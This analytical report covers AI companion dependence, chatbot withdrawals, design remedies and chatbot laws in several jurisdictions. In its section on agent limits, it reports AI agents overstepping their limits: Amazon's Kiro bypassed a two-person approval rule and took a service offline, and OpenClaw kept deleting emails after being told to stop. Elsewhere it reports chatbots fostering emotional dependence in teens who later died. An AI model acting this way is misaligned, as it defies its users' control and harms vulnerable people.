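Character.AI, whose users took part in several of the studies of loneliness, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. It had faced lawsuits from families who said their teenage children harmed themselves or died by suicide after using it, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told users it hoped to sell the platform and would otherwise wind it down. It pointed them to sources of support and reminded them that they could export their data, though an export would save a companion's messages without the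 model that wrote them.

Character.ai said on December 2 that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the auction for its brand, apps and AI models with a bid of more than $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Adults would keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but accounts belonging to under-18s would not transfer. A court is due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8.

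Keeping a companion running this way puts its users' privacy at risk. *Private chats could be part of this AI company's bankruptcy sale* (Bradbury, 2026) reports that 42 attorneys general objected to an earlier version of the deal, which covered chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. According to a Justice Department filing quoted in the article, the company's chatbots had told users that they wouldn't share what they heard. Character.AI denies that it is selling data to a data buyer and says the chats are being transferred so that people can keep using their accounts. The chats that make a companion seem to know its user also contain her secrets, and if she deletes her account, she loses the companion.

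Users also know little about the buyer, which had existed for one day when Character.AI selected its initial $10 million bid. If the sale goes through, adults will keep their companions for now, but the buyer could later change the models, raise prices or close the service.

The companion app Soulmate shut down without a buyer. Some users rebuilt their companion on another service, while others grieved for it as they would for someone who had died, according to research by Jaime Banks that Lai summarizes. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026) points out that no platform has deliberately designed how such relationships should end.

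### Whether attached users would block a recall

Critics of dependence fear that attached users would stop anyone from withdrawing a faulty AI system. The protests give some support to this fear, since OpenAI gave in within days and Replika within seven weeks. Replika's case is more worrying because the company had removed the feature after a regulator raised concerns about children.

But the protesters won less than they wanted. Replika restored the feature only for existing users, and OpenAI eventually retired GPT-4o anyway. Companies also have their own reasons to give in to paying customers. The Italian regulator didn't give in, and in 2025 it fined Replika's parent company €5 million. Boles reports that the app is still banned in Italy.

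Neither episode closely resembles a recall. OpenAI presented GPT-5 as an improvement and did not tell users that GPT-4o was too dangerous to keep. Adults who used Replika could reasonably object that a danger to children was no reason to change their own companions. People might be more willing to give up a chatbot if they were told it had given someone lethal advice. They might also refuse to believe it, particularly if their own companion had always been kind to them. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) proposes, as a hypothesis for others to test, that companions can make users protective of them.

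In a real recall, a regulator also couldn't let people return to the old version, the remedy that worked best in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment. Lai's data suggest that warning people early, explaining the fault and offering several replacements might be a partial substitute, calming some of the anger even if it did nothing for the grief. Of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", about half made claims about users' rights, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. Expressions of grief were no more common in the posts about being forced. Thirty-one posts are weak evidence for a policy, but these steps would be easy to try.

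Attached users may also face organized opposition from the families of people harmed by a chatbot. Character.AI blamed its bankruptcy partly on legal and regulatory pressure, and the parents who sued it contributed more to that outcome than any user who wanted to keep a companion. These cases suggest that attached users can delay a chatbot's withdrawal and win exceptions from a company that earns money from them, but they haven't yet stopped a determined regulator.

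A survey experiment could test the fear more directly. Researchers could tell users of companion apps that a regulator plans to withdraw their app, and randomly vary whether the stated reason is cost, a risk to children or a risk to the users themselves. They could compare who signs a petition against the withdrawal. If attached users signed as often when told of a risk to themselves as when given the other reasons, critics would have much better evidence for the fear.

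### Passing adjustment or lasting dependence

Distress in the first weeks without an AI can't show lasting dependence, because people also grieve for pets and recover. De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine various losses, and the users expected to mourn a pet somewhat more than their Replika (75 against 64 on a 100-point scale).

Some habits weaken once people break them, as they did when Allcott and colleagues paid people to use social media less. But the participants had agreed to cut down, and they could still reach their friends on the apps.

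Counting forum posts can't show whether people have stopped relying on AI companions, because users may post less when they recover, give up complaining or move to a rival. Researchers would have to follow the same people from before a companion disappeared until at least six months afterwards, asking about sleep, work and time with friends. A user who sleeps badly in the first week, but after a month is sleeping normally and has stopped looking for a replacement, was adjusting to a loss. One who still can't sleep after six months, or sleeps only after rebuilding the companion elsewhere, depends on having one.

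In a month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who chose to say goodbye to the model had reported much more sadness about the conversations ending than those who didn't (66 against 36 on a 100-point scale). Sadder participants were also keener to seek AI companionship in future. The researchers point out that growing attachment isn't worrying in itself, because in good human relationships the excitement also fades while the bond deepens. But they took their last measurements as people lost access, so the trial can't show how long the wish for AI companionship lasted.

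Skills are easier to test. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomized crossover trials, in which each doctor would work with AI for one period and without it for another, in random order. Researchers could measure detection rates right after the AI is switched off and again after 50 and 200 examinations. They could also tell a random half of the doctors that their rate had dropped. If those doctors recovered at once, they had been paying less attention. If all the doctors needed 200 examinations to recover, they were out of practice, and a clinic could schedule regular days without AI. If the rate was still low a year later, the doctors had lost skill that they couldn't easily regain.

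The same test should include trainees who have always had AI. Unlike experienced doctors, who can recover skills that have weakened, these trainees may never have developed the skills. If they took as long as complete beginners to perform well without AI, they would have learned almost nothing about working unaided during their years of using it.

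## Whether design and law can make reliance safe

A clinic can schedule days without AI once it has decided which skills its doctors need to keep. Companies that sell assistants to the public have a harder task, because one customer may want to keep a skill that another would gladly lose.

### Reliance that people would endorse

In January 2026, Anthropic proposed a standard in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), a document it uses to train Claude. Under this standard, acceptable reliance is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude can supply it. Claude should respond differently if the person has said they want to improve, or if it can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in their interest. Claude can give people emotional support while encouraging them to have other support in their lives.

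By this standard, Ines could delegate her train bookings and write her own apologies, or do the reverse. Mill would find the standard too permissive, since it accepts a life of delegated decisions as long as the person approves. But people who disagree about what makes a good life can all use it.

A standard for safe reliance is hard to apply to a single conversation. A user who asks a model once to write an apology to her sister is probably just tired, but a user making her fortieth such request this year might be dismayed to learn the number. A model without memory of earlier conversations can't tell the first request from the fortieth.

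The model then has to guess, and the best guess depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose giving a finished apology to someone who wanted to write their own does five times as much harm as questioning someone who only wanted the text. The model should then ask questions first if more than one in six users want to write their own. Nobody knows the real numbers, and they surely differ between apologies and code.

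Current models give different answers about what users want. Cheng and colleagues had models choose a user's likely goal before answering a personal question. Three leading commercial models picked a fast answer as the goal 47% to 58% of the time. Four small open-weight models, which anyone can download, picked it at most 8% of the time. With results this far apart, at least some of the guesses must have been wrong.

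Users can also misjudge themselves. Most of the people who donated their chat histories to Cheng and colleagues were wrong about how they mainly used AI, so a person could sincerely endorse a habit she doesn't have. An assistant could show Ines a monthly count of what she had delegated and ask whether she was happy with it. If she said in January that she wanted to write her own apologies, it could remind her in June. The assistant would need memory, and the company would have to accept that she wanted to use its product less.

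### Two answers to one question

Suppose Ines asks whether to leave her hospital job for one at a clinic. A directive answer might read:

> Yes, leave. You have complained about night shifts for months, and the clinic is offering regular hours. Hand in your notice this week, before you talk yourself out of it.

A supportive answer to the same question might read:

> The clinic would end your night shifts, but it pays £2,000 less a year and you've said you would miss your colleagues. Could your manager take you off nights? If she did, would you still want to go? It might help to write down which way you're leaning and to ask someone who works at the clinic what it's like. If you'd like my opinion after that, I'll give it.

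The supportive answer contains more information and doesn't refuse to give a verdict. It still influences Ines, because a question about her manager makes staying seem more realistic. This kind of answer would also be wrong for some questions. If she asked how much notice her contract required, she should get the number, and if a colleague were threatening her, a clear instruction to get away would be better than a list of considerations.

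OpenAI adopted a similar policy in August 2025, saying that ChatGPT should help people think through questions like whether to break up with a boyfriend rather than answer for them.

Cheng and colleagues tested two ways to make models less directive. First, they added a sentence to the prompt saying that the user wanted to work the matter out for themselves. This made verdicts less common in all seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A general instruction to consider the user's long-term goals wasn't enough. Second, they took personal questions that had received a verdict, generated a less directive answer to each, and trained the four small models to prefer it. This worked about as well as the added sentence.

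When 198 people compared a directive answer with a less directive one, they chose the less directive one 46% of the time. When asked which would help them develop their own interpretation, they chose the less directive one 53% of the time, which could be chance. A company would therefore lose only a little immediate approval by giving less directive answers, though companies often choose between versions on smaller differences. Of the 52 donors, 24 wanted AI to respond to personal questions with an equal balance of direction and help with their own thinking, 22 leaned toward help with their thinking, and six leaned toward being told what to do.

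These experiments measured what models wrote and which answers people preferred. They don't show whether people who get supportive answers make better decisions or rely on AI less.

### Deciding first, taking breaks and talking to other people

A stricter design makes people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In a 2021 experiment that Cheng and colleagues cite, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and other ways of making people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. These methods reduced overreliance more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. The result may not carry over to a question like whether to leave a job, because the tasks in the experiment had correct answers and that question doesn't. Writing down her first leaning would at least give Ines something to compare with her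 later decision.

Reminders to take a break, which OpenAI introduced for long ChatGPT sessions in 2025, are easier to add but unlikely to do much about dependence. Someone who talks to a chatbot for half an hour six times a day spends three hours on it and never triggers a two-hour reminder. The young adults who told Milton and colleagues that they felt dependent stood out for how often they used chatbots rather than how long their sessions lasted. Reminders that a chatbot isn't human are similarly limited, since many people who are attached to one already know that.

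There is better evidence for making chatbots act less human. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who used colder models became less attached and were no worse off. But De Freitas and colleagues found that warmth brings relief in the moment, so a very cold chatbot would give people less of that relief when they are distressed.

Developers don't agree that human-likeness is a fault. Askell and Carlsmith think that encouraging some human-like qualities in Claude may be desirable, partly because it learned its concepts from human writing. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues object in *When Constitutional AI Outpaces the Technology* that treating an AI system as close to a person causes its own harms. Anthropic could test part of this disagreement by randomly varying how Claude describes itself and asking users how much they would miss Claude.

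Shi and colleagues propose limiting how much a chatbot remembers from emotional conversations, because memory makes it feel familiar. These limits could backfire, because a chatbot that forgets Ines's earlier requests can't tell her that this is the fortieth apology she has asked it to help with. The evidence for the limits is also weak. Memory had little effect on attachment in Kirk and colleagues' trial, though the trial lasted only a month.

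Shi and colleagues also want chatbots to regularly encourage users to take their worries to a friend, relative or professional. This seems sensible for Ines, who has a sister and a partner. It is less useful to someone with nobody to call. A suggestion that appears after every sad message would also soon annoy most people.

### Companies testing their own products

OpenAI tests whether its models encourage emotional reliance. Its October 2025 report on sensitive conversations described a test of an updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations that suggested such reliance. An automated grader judged that 97% of the updated model's answers met OpenAI's guidelines, compared with 50% for the previous GPT-5. Clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI also said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models.

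The improvement is probably real, because the clinicians and the automated grader both found one. But OpenAI wrote the guidelines, chose the conversations and reported the results. The tests also grade single answers, so a chatbot could pass by mentioning a user's friends at the right moments and still be the first thing she turns to every evening. OpenAI would have to follow users for months to find out whether they still rely on it this way.

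*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a well-being app called Flourish that followed students for only six weeks. In autumn 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges either to get the app or to wait for it. Its chatbot, Sunnie, asks how a student feels, talks briefly, and then suggests an activity, such as paying someone a compliment or going for a walk. The researchers asked students to use the app at least twice a week, and the students used it on about three and a half days a week.

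By the sixth week, students with the app reported more positive feelings than the others, a small to medium difference (0.33 standard deviations). Loneliness fell in both groups during the term, but slightly faster among students with the app, who also did better on belonging and resilience. The app made no significant difference to negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress.

The company was closely involved in this research. Cachia and Zhao work for Flourish and sit on its board, and Julian De Freitas advises it and owns shares. He also led the study in which Flourish was the only app that never pressured users to stay when they said goodbye. The researchers who recruited students and collected the data had no such ties.

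The comparison with a waiting list is a bigger weakness, because students who know they have received a well-being app may report feeling better whatever it does. Several of the differences also only narrowly reached statistical significance. Cachia and colleagues suspect that the social benefits came from encouraging students to do things with other people, which would support the case for referral. They could test this by giving half the users a version of Sunnie that talks but never suggests contacting anyone.

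The trial didn't measure dependence. Flourish rewards regular use with badges and streaks, so it too may build a habit. But students typically spent only five to twenty minutes a week on it, and the trial suggests that a chatbot can be mildly helpful without taking up much time.

### Limits on what an agent can do

Better answers don't help much when an agent acts before its user has read anything. Wang and colleagues argue that people need more options between handing over a whole task and doing it by hand. In the incidents they describe, companies could often respond only by limiting a product for everyone. For example, Microsoft capped the length of Bing conversations, and the design company Figma switched off a feature.

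Asking for approval at each step doesn't solve the problem. People stop reading the requests, and the agent may skip asking or may not be set up to ask where approval matters most. An agent can even inherit the authority that was meant to check it. Amazon's Kiro, for example, took over an engineer's access rights, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes, and took a service offline for about 13 hours.

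Instructions typed to an agent are also weak protection, because the model weighs them against its other instructions. When an agent called OpenClaw began deleting a Meta researcher's emails, she used her phone to tell it to stop, but it continued. She had to get to her computer to end the program, and by then it had deleted more than 200 emails.

The most reliable limits are therefore those the agent can't reinterpret. Ines's bank could refuse any payment by the agent above £50. Her email provider could let the agent write drafts but not send them, or hold each message for ten minutes. Her permission could expire every month unless she renewed it. A stop button could cut off the agent's access to her accounts instead of sending it another instruction. Deleted files could stay recoverable for 30 days, since nobody can restore a file once its backup is gone.

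The incidents Wang and colleagues describe show where such controls were missing, but they don't prove that the controls would have worked. The controls also protect Ines better from sudden mistakes than from slow dependence. An agent that only drafts her messages to Tomas could still leave her unable to write one herself. Monthly renewal would give her a regular occasion to reconsider, though she might soon approve that without thinking too.

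### Deaths and lawsuits

Lawmakers acted mainly because young people had died. In the best-known case, a 14-year-old Character.AI user died in February 2024. His mother, who had tried to limit his use, sued. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others, so no jury ruled on her claim that the chatbot had fueled his obsession. SiliconANGLE (2025) describes the suicide of a 13-year-old girl who reportedly had sexualized conversations with a role-playing chatbot.

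The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, told a US Senate hearing that he had talked to ChatGPT for months. Shi and colleagues quote messages from the parents' testimony in which the chatbot claimed to know him better than his brother did and called itself his friend. The family is suing OpenAI, which denies responsibility for his death. Wang and colleagues describe a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of growing dependence on a chatbot in the Chai app.

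Chat records can show what a chatbot wrote to someone who later died, but not whether he would have lived without it, because people in despair also seek out chatbots. A court can find that a company was careless, and lawmakers can require chatbots to refer suicidal users to a crisis line, without settling that question. But these cases led American lawmakers to focus on children and suicide, and the laws contain little about adults who can no longer decide anything alone.

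### Laws in force in December 2026

China's rules address dependence most directly. The rules, translated in full by the Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所 in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), cover services offered to the public in China that imitate a person's character and way of communicating and provide continuing emotional interaction. Providers may not induce emotional dependence by excessively pleasing users, or make replacing social contact a goal of their service. If a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation, which would rule out the "one more thing" tactic that De Freitas and colleagues tested. Providers must also warn users before closing a service, and may not offer virtual partners or relatives to anyone under 18.

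Question-answering services, work assistants and educational tools are exempt from the rules only if they don't involve continuing emotional interaction. A general assistant that someone confides in every evening might be covered, but the rules set no threshold for how much confiding is enough. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticize the definitions as imprecise.

California's law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. ChatGPT does much more than that, and CalMatters (2025) reported that the law would apply to it. Shi and colleagues want the law to cover ChatGPT unambiguously.

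An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps against manipulative strategies for increasing engagement, according to the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis of the July 2025 text. The final law omits that duty, and amendments "significantly narrow" the bill, in the words of a later analysis by the Legislature. Child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media eventually opposed the bill because of its exemptions, while the industry group TechNet opposed it as a threat to innovation. The California Senate Judiciary Committee has since considered another bill, SB 300, that would expand SB 243's protections.

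New York's law has been in force since November 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) describes its transparency and safety provisions as similar to California's. The law covers systems designed to simulate a lasting human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings and discussing personal matters. A general assistant that does all three might be covered, though its maker could argue that it wasn't designed to simulate a relationship.

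The European Union has no law specifically for AI companions, but its AI Act covers them along with assistants and agents. Article 50, which has applied since August 2, 2026, requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI. The Act also bans AI systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people or by exploiting their age, disability or social or economic situation. Loneliness is not one of the listed vulnerabilities, and a chatbot can make someone dependent without manipulating them.

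| | China | California | New York | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure that it is AI | To all users | To known minors, and to others if a reasonable person would be misled | To all users | To all users, unless it is obvious |
| Reminders during long use | Every two hours | Every three hours, for known minors | Every three hours | None |
| Suicide risk | Intervene and alert a guardian or emergency contact | Refer to crisis services | Refer to crisis services | No specific duty |
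| Ban on inducing dependence | Yes | No | No | Only through banned manipulation or exploitation |
| Main sanction | Fines up to 200,000 yuan; suspension of the service | Lawsuits by injured people, for at least $1,000 per violation | Fines up to $15,000 a day | Fines up to 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices |

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The inquiry covers makers of general assistants and could reveal some internal data that outsiders lack, but it doesn't require any company to change its product.

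None of these laws was written for personal agents. If Ines's chatbot counts as a companion chatbot under California's SB 243, its maker must have a plan for responding to suicidal users, but the law doesn't limit what the chatbot may send or buy in her name.

### Paternalism and privacy

Adults may reasonably resent a government that decides how close they can get to a chatbot. In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, 辛 (2026) compares the American state laws with China's draft rules. The American laws mostly leave the relationship to the user and intervene in extreme cases such as suicide, whereas China's approach treats users as vulnerable and tries to build social values into the product.

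How paternalistic a rule is depends on what it does to people who disagree with it. A duty to let users leave enforces their own decision. A reminder every two hours takes a few seconds of their time. A cap on the AI's memory is a heavier burden, since it protects people who might become too attached by taking a feature away from others who want it.

The duty to alert someone else is the most intrusive. Chinese providers must contact a guardian or emergency contact when a user is clearly in a life-threatening situation, which might save the user's life. But the duty also applies when a user has suffered or is about to suffer a major financial loss, and a man who has hidden his gambling from his wife might stop confiding in an AI that could alert her. 董 and 汪 want regulators to consider users' mental state as well as their age when deciding who needs special protection. This would identify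 vulnerable users more accurately, but companies would have to examine private conversations even more closely.

### People with nobody else

Rules that make AI companions colder or harder to get could hurt isolated people most. China's regulators seem to have taken this risk seriously. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* describes a December 2025 draft that would have barred services from imitating an elderly user's relatives. The final rules dropped that ban and encourage companionship for older people, with clear warnings about the risks.

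Lawmakers could protect severely lonely users from pressure to stay or spend money without taking their AI companions away. That is a sensible compromise given how little anyone knows about these users. A widow who talks to an AI imitation of her husband may be comforted or may stop seeing her friends, and no trial has tested which is more common.

### Evasion

California's strongest protections apply only to users whom a company knows to be minors, which gives companies a reason not to find out users' ages. In China, a user can probably reset the two-hour clock by taking a short break. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) adds that China's rules probably don't apply to foreign providers, and people anywhere can run an open-weight companion on their own computers.

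Some of the penalties are also small. Latham & Watkins put China's largest fine at about $30,000. An app with a million subscribers paying $5 a month earns that in less than five hours. The power to suspend a service is a much stronger deterrent, and so are California's lawsuits if many people can show that a violation injured them.

The fact that these laws are easy to evade is a better reason to improve them than to abandon them. Most people use the popular apps with the default settings, so a rule that changed the defaults at five large companies would affect far more people than the few who avoid it by setting up their own companions.

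### Rules for companions and dependence on assistants

Shi and colleagues argue that the laws target the wrong products, because people often begin confiding in a general assistant while using it for something else. They want rules to depend on what a system does rather than what its maker designed it for. Under their proposal, companies would tell new users that the assistant may change whom they turn to for support, and would notify them whenever a conversation moved from a task to their feelings. Companies would also have to stop using engagement measures in emotional conversations, and the largest would have to publish independent audits of whether heavy use is associated with loneliness.

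The objection is strong against New York's definition and weaker against California's, which depends on what a chatbot can do. Among the proposed remedies, a notice that a conversation has become emotional would interrupt Ines just as she mentioned her sister, and nobody has shown that it would make her more likely to ring her sister. An audit that found heavy users lonelier would repeat survey findings unless companies also randomly varied the features. Separating emotional conversations from engagement targets is more promising, because it removes a reason to prolong them and wouldn't interrupt users.

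Shi and colleagues' proposals also leave out dependence that isn't emotional. Someone who asks an assistant what to eat, what to wear and whether to resign may never say how she feels, and so would never get a notice.

Lawmakers could avoid deciding which products count as companions by regulating conduct. They could require every chatbot to let people leave and every shopping agent to disclose commissions. Regulators could check the first requirement by saying goodbye to a chatbot a few hundred times, as De Freitas and colleagues did. A general ban on inducing dependence is much harder to enforce, because regulators would need long randomized trials to show that a particular design caused the dependence. Companies have the data to run such trials but have rarely published them.
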